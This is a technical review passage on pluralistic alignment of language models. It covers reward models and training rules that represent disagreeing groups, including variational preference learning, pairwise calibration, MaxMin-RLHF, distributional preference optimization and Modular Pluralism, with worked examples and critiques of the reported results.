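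Variational preference learning, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces the prototype weights with a list of numbers, *z*, that has no fixed meaning. The reward depends on *z*:

P(A ≻ B | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, z) − r(B, z)))

An encoder network reads several comparisons by the same judge and produces a probability distribution over *z*. The encoder and the reward model train together to maximize

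E_{z∼q} [log P(choices | z)] − β · KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when *z* helps predict the judge's choices. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the encoder's distribution *q* for moving far from a standard distribution *p*, which discourages the encoder from memorizing each judge. In the example with two groups, *z* could be a single number, positive for the first group and negative for the second, which is enough for the reward model to recover gaps of +2.20 and −2.20.

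Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10–25% over existing methods in predicting user-specific rewards on language tasks where users had conflicting preferences. The encoder also estimates its uncertainty about a new user, so the system can select the most informative comparisons and the user has fewer questions to answer.

Later work found that this method can end up behaving like a single reward model. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) plotted *z* for users of different types. On a simple dataset about pets, the types formed separate clusters. On harder datasets, where each type valued a quality such as helpfulness or honesty, all the users merged into one cluster. Kim and Kim argue that this happens because varied text is hard for the encoder to summarize in a short list of numbers, while the reward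 model receives the full prompt and response and can fit the choices reasonably well without *z*. If this happened in the two-group example, the reward gap would go back to 0.32 for everyone.

They also describe a simple check, which is to reverse all of a user's choices, so that every response the user preferred becomes the rejected one, and run the encoder again. If *z* contains anything about the user's preferences, it should change. It stayed nearly the same in the collapsed models, but in a model that worked, its average value changed sign and its spread stayed the same.

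Kim and Kim build this check into training. For each user, they create an imaginary opposite and add a loss that is lowest when the pair's average values of *z* point in opposite directions and their spreads match. They also make the encoder's distribution more flexible and let the influence of *z* on the reward vary by user. They report less collapse and more accurate predictions. As with the original method, the gain is in predicting choices. The user types in the harder datasets were criteria for judging text, which may be easier or harder to tell apart than real social groups.

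### No information about the judge

Many datasets don't record who made each choice. Distributional preference learning deals with this by giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single one. Poddar and colleagues describe two versions: one learns the mean and variance of the reward across people, and the other sorts rewards into categories. If the rewards in the first version are independent and normally distributed, the probability that a random judge prefers A is

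P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where μ is the mean, s² is the variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance marks a response as one that people disagree about, which a single score can't do.

The method has to rely on patterns across many pairs of responses, because one pair is not enough to find these numbers. A share of 58% fits a mean gap of 0.2 with a combined spread of 1, but it also fits a gap of 2 with a spread of 10. Poddar and colleagues point out that the method can't predict what a particular user wants, and it is among the methods they report beating by 10–25%. A developer could use it to identify a divisive response, but not to decide which people should receive that response.

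Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several complete reward functions instead, each with a weight. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer A should equal the share of judges who prefer A. This property is called pairwise calibration. The set's prediction for a pair, and the error that it tries to minimize, are

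p̂(A ≻ B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

error = E[ (p̂ − p*)² ]

where α_j is the weight of reward function r_j, the indicator 1[·] is 1 if the function prefers A and 0 otherwise, and p* is the true share of judges who prefer A.

In the example with two groups, a pair of functions would be perfectly calibrated if the one that ranks A higher had weight 0.58 and the one that ranks B higher had weight 0.42. These weights differ from the groups' sizes, 0.60 and 0.40, because each function always gives the same ranking, while people within a group sometimes disagree. Many different populations could produce the same shares, so Halpern and colleagues don't claim to find the real groups.

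Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions can be accurate however large the population is, with the number needed growing in proportion to one divided by the acceptable error. To see why, suppose we pick 25 judges at random and have a reward function for each that reproduces all of their choices. The share of these judges who prefer A estimates the true share with a mean squared error of at most 0.25/25, or 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. In practice nobody has the judges' reward functions, and Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for one prompt with every share known.

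Another of their theorems limits how much weight can go to outliers, functions that disagree with judges far more often than the best single function does. The limit is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, one of the datasets they used, an average of 63% of judges choose the majority response, so even the best function disagrees with a random judge at least 37% of the time. Only functions that disagree more than 74% of the time would count as outliers, and the theorem would still allow them to have more than half the weight.

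Halpern and colleagues' practical method trains one reward model at a time. The first learns to match the share of judges who preferred each response, whereas many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote and lose the disagreement. Each later model trains on the remaining error, and the method then recalculates the weight given to each model. They trained eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. Three contain human judgments, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 judges per comparison, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses scores from other models.

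On new prompts, two to four reward models were often enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and the improvement leveled off at around six. This is a real gain in matching distributions, but the baseline is weak because the single function has to predict that everyone prefers the same response. In the two-group example, it predicts 100% when the true share is 58%, a squared error of 0.42², or 0.18. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.32 predicts the 58% correctly. The test therefore shows that several fixed rankings represent disagreement better than one, but not that they predict the shares better than an ordinary reward model whose scores are converted into probabilities.

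The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that a developer can use each reward function to train a separate version of the language model. A system can then choose a version at random according to the weights, for distributional pluralism, or let the user choose one, for steerable pluralism. Halpern and colleagues didn't train these versions. Instead, they had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed substantially.

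Even perfect pairwise calibration would not guarantee distributional pluralism, which depends on how often people would choose each answer from the full set. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody ranks B first. If people were instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50–50, but a third of them would rank B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't determine these frequencies and that judges would need to rank more responses at once.

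### The limit set by the candidate responses

A reward model for free text can only learn preferences that show up in the responses judges see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious judge can only choose the best secular one.

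In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show that this is a common problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, three of the responses varied along one of two dimensions that summarize much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Survival values emphasize economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasize individual autonomy.

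People's preferences varied widely in every country, although the most common position was near the middle. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied far less. In English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one reflecting survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not consistently help.

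Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one type of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. They prompt one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The prompt doesn't mention the two dimensions, but the proportion of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the proportion with a survival response to 53%.

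To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of human preferences, and compared three sources of candidate responses: one model sampled independently, the 21 models originally used in PRISM, and one model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o chose the response that best fitted a given value, and the researchers used several methods to train two Llama models on those choices. The trained model's responses beat the original model's roughly 70–90% of the time when the candidates were negatively correlated, but only about as often as chance when they were sampled independently, even from 21 models.

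This is a gain in steering towards a broad value, and the same GPT-4o judge labeled the training data and scored the results. On PRISM responses that the researchers had labeled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. Because the judge was the same throughout, its errors can't easily explain the difference between the candidate sets. But the experiment doesn't show that people from any particular group would prefer the trained model's responses.

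Zhang and colleagues then used the sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of human choices. For the first prompt in each conversation, judges saw three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response from Llama. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH, an older Anthropic dataset.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
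| Judges | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per judge | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The larger number of comparisons per judge should help methods such as PAL and variational preference learning, which infer a judge's type from repeated choices. Having at least ten judges for some prompts should help with pairwise calibration. If the true share is 58%, the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.061 with four judges and 0.024 with ten. A test that uses the judges' observed shares would show this much error on average even for a perfect set of reward functions. Judges also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

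The sampling method makes missing responses less common but doesn't eliminate them. Two in five sets in the earlier test still had no traditional response, and a value that the model doesn't associate with "diverse values" may never appear. The mix of candidates also affects an ordinary pooled reward, because a response's Borda score depends on the other candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that adding near-duplicates of one response can change the rewards of the others. A developer who pools judgments on a more varied set of candidates will therefore get a different ranking, but it will still be a single ranking for everyone.

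## Training a model's answers on the preferences of several groups

A reward model only scores responses, so a developer still needs a rule that turns the scores into behavior. A poor rule can erase the distinctions between groups' preferences that earlier steps preserved. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of the field that a language model can fail to combine people's judgments in a desirable way even when the reward model used to train it does so.

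In the previous section's example, a 60% majority prefers response A nine times out of ten, and a 40% minority prefers B just as often. Pooling their judgments gives A 58% support and a reward 0.32 higher than B's.

### How training amplifies a small lead

Developers usually train the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

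Here π₀ is the starting model's distribution over responses and π is the trained model's. The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If training works perfectly, the result has an exact formula, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give in this form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^{β r(x, y)} / Σ_{y′} π₀(y′ | x) · e^{β r(x, y′)}

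Training multiplies each response's original probability by e^{βr}, then rescales the results to sum to one. With two responses, this multiplies the odds of A against B by e^{0.32β}. If the starting model gives each response half the time and β is 10, the odds become about 25 to 1, so the trained model gives A 96% of the time. The reward model correctly predicts that 58% of judgments favor A, so it is not the source of this skew.

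With no penalty, the model would always give A, however small A's lead. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that such a model would switch entirely from B to A as support for A rose from just under half to just over half.

### Matching the proportions in the reward

The same formula shows when the lead stays the right size. With β = 1 and an even start, the odds of A are e^{0.32}, or 1.38 to 1, which is 58 to 42. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a model preference matching if its probabilities are the ones that the rewards imply:

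π(y | x) = e^{r(x, y)} / Σ_{y′} e^{r(x, y′)}

Ordinary penalized training reaches this target only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does. If the starting model gave A 20% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that only to 26%. If it never gave A, no reward could change that. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. Such collapse may be common, because when they drew two responses to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one nearly all of the pair's combined probability.

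Their solution replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The bonus, −log π, is larger for responses the model rarely gives. Suppose A's reward is 0.32 and B's is 0. If the model gives A 96% of the time, reward plus bonus is 0.36 for A and about 3.3 for B, so training shifts probability towards B. When the model gives A 58% of the time, both totals are 0.87, and no shift would improve the objective. The starting model no longer appears in the objective, so its biases don't affect the ideal result.

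But the starting model also keeps the text readable. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model trained on real text may not score them low enough. With the small open model OPT-1.3B, the simple version of the method raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens are, from about 7 to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that the starting model gives at least a minimum probability, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

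Xiao and colleagues tested this version by comparing the language model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses with the reward model's. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after ordinary training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. The match clearly improved but was still not close. For comparison, a model in the two-group example that gives A 96% of the time instead of 58% has a divergence of only 0.40. Llama trained this way also wrote responses averaging 254 tokens, up from 108, probably because a longer response has a lower probability and so receives a larger bonus. They compared the models only with the reward model, so it remains unclear whether the models match any human population.

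Matching a pooled reward also becomes less accurate with more than two responses. Suppose we bring back the compromise C, which each group likes slightly less than its own favorite but much more than the other group's. A preference-matching model would give A, B and C about 32%, 22% and 46% of the time. If people in each group chose among the three according to their group's rewards, the population's shares would be about 36%, 26% and 38%. The model gives the compromise too often because the pooled reward doesn't represent either group.

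### Using each group's own reward

With separate rewards, the simplest rule is to condition on the group, by training either one model per group or one model that takes the group as an input. Each group's reward is 2.20 higher for its favorite answer. If the starting model favors neither answer, then at β = 10 each group gets its favorite almost every time. At β = 1, the model gives A 90% of the time for the majority and 10% for the minority, which matches each group's own split. This is a form of steerable pluralism, but it doesn't determine what the model should do when nobody specifies a group.

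Averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by their shares of the population, would give a gap of 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 2.20, or 0.44. With β = 10, the model would give A 99% of the time, even more lopsided than with the pooled reward.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

max_π min_g E_{y∼π}[r_g(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

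*MPO* (2025) relates this rule to weighted averaging: it is equivalent to using whichever weights make the average reward lowest.

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need group labels, but it does need several comparisons from each judge. It assigns each judge to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned judges, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, each towards the preferences of the group with the lowest average reward at that point.

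In the example, suppose each group's favorite scores 1.1 and the other response scores −1.1. The worst-off group does best when the model splits its answers evenly between A and B, even if the majority is 95% of the population. If C is available, each group ranks it only slightly below its favorite. With a weak penalty, the model would therefore give C nearly every time, which may be a fair compromise but is poor distributional pluralism.

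The even split also depends on where each group's scale starts. Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between a group's rewards, so adding 2.2 to both of the minority's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The majority would then be worse off under any mix of A and B, and the same rule would choose A every time. To decide which group is worst off, a developer has to assume where each group's scale starts, and pairwise judgments can't test that assumption.

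Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, with film reviews as prompts. In a simulated population, 80% preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Training with a single reward produced text that was positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. This was an easy case, because one response could satisfy both groups.

They then tested Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, on three pairs of groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the judges. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat the original model's according to each group's preferences. Each ratio is the size of the first group to that of the second in the data for the single reward model.

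| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix of the two groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on evenly mixed groups, so a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the gains were 2 to 8 points for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 mix and 1 to 2 points for the other group. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be noise, although they all favor MaxMin-RLHF.

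### Choosing an opinion before writing the response

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which aims to make a model's answers match the share of a population that holds each view. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on pairs of responses without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. When people disagree, some pairs push the model towards one answer and others towards another, and the answer preferred in more pairs prevails. In Yao and colleagues' training runs, DPO taught the model to favor the majority's preferred responses, but the model got steadily worse on pairs where the preferred response expressed a minority view.

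Their method makes the model choose an opinion, which they call a belief, before it writes the response. For a question about how the European Union has responded to climate change, the belief might be "somewhat good job". The probability of a response *y* is then a sum over beliefs *b*:

P(y | x) = Σ_b P(b | x) · P(y | b, x)

Training involves four steps:

1. For each question, calculate the share of the group that holds each belief.
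2. Give each belief a special token and a short description, which the model must write before its response.
3. Move the model's probabilities for the belief tokens towards the group's shares.
4. Put a belief in the model's context and use DPO to make it favor a response that expresses this belief over one that expresses a different belief.

The loss for one example has a part for predicting the belief and a part for writing a matching response:

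L = KL(P_M(b | x), P_H(b | x)) − log P_M(b | x) − log σ(m)

m = κ · [ log( P_M(y⁺ | x, b) / P₀(y⁺ | x, b) ) − log( P_M(y⁻ | x, b) / P₀(y⁻ | x, b) ) ]

The first two terms train the model on how common each belief is and how to write it out. In the last term, y⁺ is the response that fits the belief, y⁻ is the rejected response, P₀ is the model before this stage of training, κ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. This term shrinks as training raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻.

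Conflicting preferences no longer cancel out, because the model can learn to prefer A after stating one belief and B after stating another. If the beliefs in the two-group example are "A is better" and "B is better", the model should state the first 58% of the time and the second 42% of the time, then write the matching response. The developer can choose different target shares, such as 60% and 40% to reflect the groups' sizes.

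Yao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA questions, using the actual shares of people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa who chose each answer. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the questions and wrote the responses. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the beliefs of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and each country's answers.

| Training method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
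|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Group Distributional Preference Optimization | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The method reduced the distance by 34% to 44% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while DPO more than doubled it. GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern. This is better evidence of distributional pluralism than the tests of preference matching or MaxMin-RLHF, because the targets come from national surveys. However, Yao and colleagues split the generated dialogues into training and test sets and don't mention holding out whole questions, so the test set may have included paraphrases of training questions.

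Most of the improvement comes from training on the belief shares. When Yao and colleagues used only that part of the loss, the distance still fell substantially, but it fell little when they used only the DPO part. In this respect the method resembles Suh and colleagues' fine-tuning on survey distributions, with an added stage for writing free text.

That added stage is much less reliable. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of Pythia's responses contained the stated belief, up from 44% to 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. The mix of opinions in the responses may therefore be quite different from the mix of stated beliefs, and the distances in the table measure only the stated beliefs.

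A second test used real Amazon reviews of 692 films. The model had to predict a rating from 1 to 5 and then write a matching review. The method again came closest to the actual distribution of ratings, and its reviews were the most consistent with the ratings it gave. But Amazon reviewers are self-selected, and a star rating expresses a much simpler belief than a view on a political question.

The method's practical limits are that it requires a separate model for each group and data that state people's beliefs explicitly. When no such data exist, Yao and colleagues suggest using software that detects the stance of a text.

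### Estimating the shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues try to match a population's shares without group labels or stated beliefs. They assume that everyone has a fixed ranking of the responses, and they aim to give each response as often as people rank it first. If 42% of people prefer B to A, at most 42% can have B as their favorite. The smallest share that a response wins against any rival is therefore an upper limit on its share of first choices. The method makes the model's probabilities proportional to these limits:

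u_i = min_{j≠i} P(i ≻ j)

π(i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j

This gives exactly the right result with only two responses (58% and 42% in the example), but it can be very inaccurate with more. In the earlier example of a population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, all three limits are 0.5, so the model would give B a third of the time although B is nobody's favorite. Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that, with *M* responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee each response more than 2/*M* of its proportional share.

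A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film rating service. It trained a table of probabilities instead of a language model. The proportionality score was the worst-represented film's probability divided by its share of first choices, so 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.49, while ordinary reward training scored 0 because it left some films out completely. But people preferred the method's choices to randomly chosen films only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary reward training.

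The results for language models are weaker, and all the judges were simulated. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favorite colors and on preferences about expertise and style that GPT-4.1 simulated. Proportionality was higher than with DPO, at 0.09 versus 0 for colors, 0.14 versus 0.13 for expertise and 0.50 versus 0.38 for style.

A developer can also set a target distribution of perspectives in advance and balance it against reward. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the target, and prove that the ideal result changes how often each perspective appears without changing the relative probabilities of the responses within it. If the new penalty has the same weight as the ordinary one, the share of A in the example falls from 96% to about 86%, and a heavier penalty moves it closer to 58%. They call their practical version stance-distribution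 matching.

### One population, several kinds of success

The next table applies the main rules to the two-group example, where A and B are the only possible responses and the starting model is equally likely to give either. The last three columns show how often a randomly chosen judge would prefer the model's response.

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
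| Pooled reward, β = 10 | 96% | 87% | 13% | 57% |
| Worst-off group, centered rewards | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match the population's shares | 58% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Condition on the group, β = 10 | 100% or 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Condition on the group, β = 1 | 90% or 10% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Replacing the pooled reward with share matching removes an error of 38 percentage points in the distribution, but slightly fewer people get the response they prefer. A developer who measures only the average win rate would conclude that the model had got worse, as in the MovieLens experiment. Focusing on the worst-off group then helps the minority a little more, but moves the model away from the population's shares. A paper can therefore report an improvement that would be a decline by another paper's measure.

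Conditioning the model on the group satisfies far more people than any single mixture of responses can. But at β = 10 the conditioned model always gives a group its favorite response, so its answers don't reflect the 10% of each group who disagree. At β = 1 the model represents this minority, but fewer people get the response they prefer.

A model could combine these rules by conditioning on the group when a prompt names one and matching the whole population's shares when it doesn't. It would then be both steerably and distributionally pluralistic, but none of these experiments tests a single model on both tasks.

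## Combining a main model with community models

*Modular Pluralism* gives the main model comments from smaller community models before it answers. Unlike fine-tuning on surveys or training on group rewards, this doesn't change the main model's weights, so it also works when a company keeps them private. If a community is missing, a developer can train another small model for it.

### From community text to an answer

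The standard version has six community models. Each is a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, trained further on either news or Reddit posts with a single political slant (left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning). The training is ordinary next-token prediction with LoRA and uses no survey answers.

To answer as a named group, or in line with a named value, the system works in three steps:

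1. Each community model writes a comment on the question.
2. The main model reads all six comments and picks the one that best reflects the group or value.
3. The main model answers the question with that comment in its prompt.

For distributional pluralism, the main model doesn't pick a comment. It answers the question six times, each time with a different comment in the prompt, and the system takes a weighted average of the six sets of option probabilities:

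P(y | x) = Σ_i w_i · P_M(y | x, m_i)

Here m_i is the comment from community *i* and w_i is that community's weight. The weights add up to one. (A third mode, for Overton pluralism, has the main model summarize all six comments in one response.)

The next table applies the formula to three communities and the earlier question about women missing out on promotions. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | After left-leaning comment (weight 0.3) | After centrist comment (weight 0.4) | After right-leaning comment (weight 0.3) | Weighted average |
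|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Somewhat likely | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.405 |
| Not very likely | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.204 |
| Very unlikely | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.116 |

The average is close to the 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% that we assumed for US adults, although no single community's column is. A system that must give one answer at a time could draw a community at random according to the weights and answer with its comment in the prompt. Over many draws, the answers would have the same distribution as the average. This method would also work for free text and without token probabilities, but *Modular Pluralism* tests the distributional mode only on multiple-choice questions.

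Averaging can't produce every distribution, because an answer's average share always lies between the lowest and highest shares that the individual comments produce. In this example, no choice of weights could raise "very unlikely" above 30%.

The result also depends on how strongly the main model reacts to a comment. Suppose an overconfident model puts 97% on "very likely" after the left-leaning comment, 97% on "somewhat likely" after the centrist one and 97% on "not very likely" after the right-leaning one, with 1% on each remaining answer. The weighted average is then 30%, 39%, 30% and 1%. These proportions come almost entirely from the weights, even though they look reasonable. Each community appears nearly unanimous, and the fourth answer has almost disappeared.

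### The gains in the original tests

The main results are for Llama-2-13B and ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5. The OpinionQA test measured steering by mode accuracy for the named group.

| Method | Llama-2-13B, chat version | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 44.8% | 53.1% |
| Prompt asking for pluralism | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| One community model, chosen by its description | 40.3% | 46.0% |
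| Modular Pluralism | 50.8% | 56.4% |

Modular Pluralism improved on the main model alone by 6.0 points for Llama and 3.3 points for ChatGPT, but the baselines are weak. The main model's prompt when used alone apparently didn't name the group. The second baseline's prompt did, but it also included the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives", which is confusing for a model that should answer as one group. The paper omits the obvious baseline, a prompt that names the group and asks for nothing else.

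The gains were largest for political parties, at 9.0 points for Llama and 8.3 for ChatGPT, which makes sense because the community models differ in their politics. Llama didn't improve on racial groups. ChatGPT improved by 5.0 points on regions and 5.5 on men and women, even though none of the community models represents a region or a sex.

In a second steering test, the model had to judge whether a value from Value Kaleidoscope supports an action, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.0%, and Llama's rose from 21.0% to 52.2%. Random guessing would score 33%, so about 12 points of Llama's 31-point gain only brought it up to chance.

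To test distributional pluralism, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and each country's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better. They used OpenAI's base model davinci-002 as the unaligned counterpart of ChatGPT, though they were not certain that the two are related.

| Main model | Alone | Prompt asking for pluralism | One community model | Modular Pluralism |
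|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-13B, chat | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| davinci-002, base | 0.360 | 0.335 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

ChatGPT had the largest reduction, at 27%. But it also had the worst starting score, and even with six community models it did worse than either base model with the same help. *Modular Pluralism* doesn't compare these distances with that of a uniform guess, so it's hard to tell how good 0.316 is.

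Some of the improvement could come from flattening, since averaging several concentrated distributions usually gives a more spread-out one. On OpinionQA, the entropy of ChatGPT's answers, which measures this spread, rose from 0.40 to 0.71. But davinci-002's entropy hardly changed, from 1.07 to 1.06, and the model still improved greatly on GlobalOpinionQA. This is the best evidence in the original tests that the comments do more than flatten the model's answers, although the entropies and distances come from different datasets.

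The results varied by country. Adding community models to the base version of Llama-2-13B reduced the distance for the United States from 0.283 to 0.217 but increased it for Nigeria from 0.274 to 0.296. Prompting alone, with a sentence naming the country, reduced Nigeria's distance to 0.260. The community models were trained on American news and on forums with mostly American and Western content.

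The remaining test used MoralChoice, with an assumed even split as the target for every ambiguous dilemma, so a flatter distribution automatically scores better there. With the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the distance on ambiguous dilemmas fell from 0.393 to 0.329, while on clear-cut ones it rose from 0.012 to 0.024. The base version of Gemma-7B, which was already less overconfident, got worse overall (0.167 to 0.202).

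### Adding an Asian or African community

The researchers tried to fix the Western slant by training a community model for each continent on CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms drawn from online communities. They then added either the Asian or the African model to the original six.

The Asian model reduced the distance by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India, and the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Other countries' scores stayed about the same. Flattening is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, because an extra comment that merely flattened the answers should have changed every country's score.

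These gains are small, and the weights may be one reason. By default all communities have equal weight, so a seventh model can move at most one seventh (14%) of the probability. If the 6.7% reduction applied to Nigeria's distance of 0.296, the new distance would be 0.276, roughly what the base version of Llama scored without community models.

A larger pool of community models can also make steering worse for some groups. When the researchers added the whole set of cultural models to the original six, ChatGPT's distance on GlobalOpinionQA fell from 0.316 to 0.300, but its distance on OpinionQA, where it had to answer as groups of Americans, rose from 0.346 to 0.470. The main model may have picked comments about customs elsewhere that had little to do with the American group in the prompt.

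### A better top answer and a worse distribution

Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on the same 22 American groups and the same questions as their own survey-trained models, with GPT-3.5 as the main model. On OpinionQA, the share of questions with the wrong top answer fell from 72.7% with ordinary prompting to 55.6%. But the Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. On the General Social Survey, the distance was 0.279, compared with 0.208 for a uniform guess.

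Both results can be true because a model that puts too much probability on the right top answer can still be further from the human answers than a uniform guess, as the earlier comparison of measures showed. Here the top answer was also wrong more than half the time, so many of the answers given high probability were wrong.

In their retest, Suh and colleagues used the steering mode, in which the main model picks one comment and answers once, instead of the weighted average. This procedure does not correct an overconfident main model. A small Llama 2 chat model with no community models scored 0.308 on the same questions, so one would expect a chat model's option probabilities to score poorly. GPT-3.5's distances without the comments and with all six averaged would have been useful comparisons. The retest shows that the steering mode does not reproduce a group's spread of opinion, but the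 distributional mode remains untested on these groups.

### The retest on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on health, where people's religion, culture and personal values often lead them to different conclusions. Its 13,601 situations, such as refusing a vaccine or donating a kidney, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions come from existing datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and Value Kaleidoscope. A language model selected the health-related items, and human checkers agreed with its choice in about 80% of a sample of items.

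They used the original community models with eight main models. The next table shows steering accuracy for the chat versions.

| Main model | Values, alone | Values, Modular Pluralism | Opinions, alone | Opinions, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.3% | 34.9% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.8% | 35.1% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 30.5% | 34.1% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.5% | 42.0% | 57.7% | 47.3% |
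| Llama-3-8B | 67.7% | 41.8% | 57.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 49.9% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.1% | 58.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 65.6% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

On opinion questions, the main model did better without the community models in all eight cases. On values, the community models helped only the three Llama 2 models, which were at or below chance on their own. The other five lost 6 to 26 points. Plausibly, a comment from a 7-billion-parameter model helps a main model that can't do the task and distracts one that can. If so, the method helps less with today's models, which are much stronger than even Qwen2.5, from 2024. However, in the original tests the largest Llama 2 model often gained the most.

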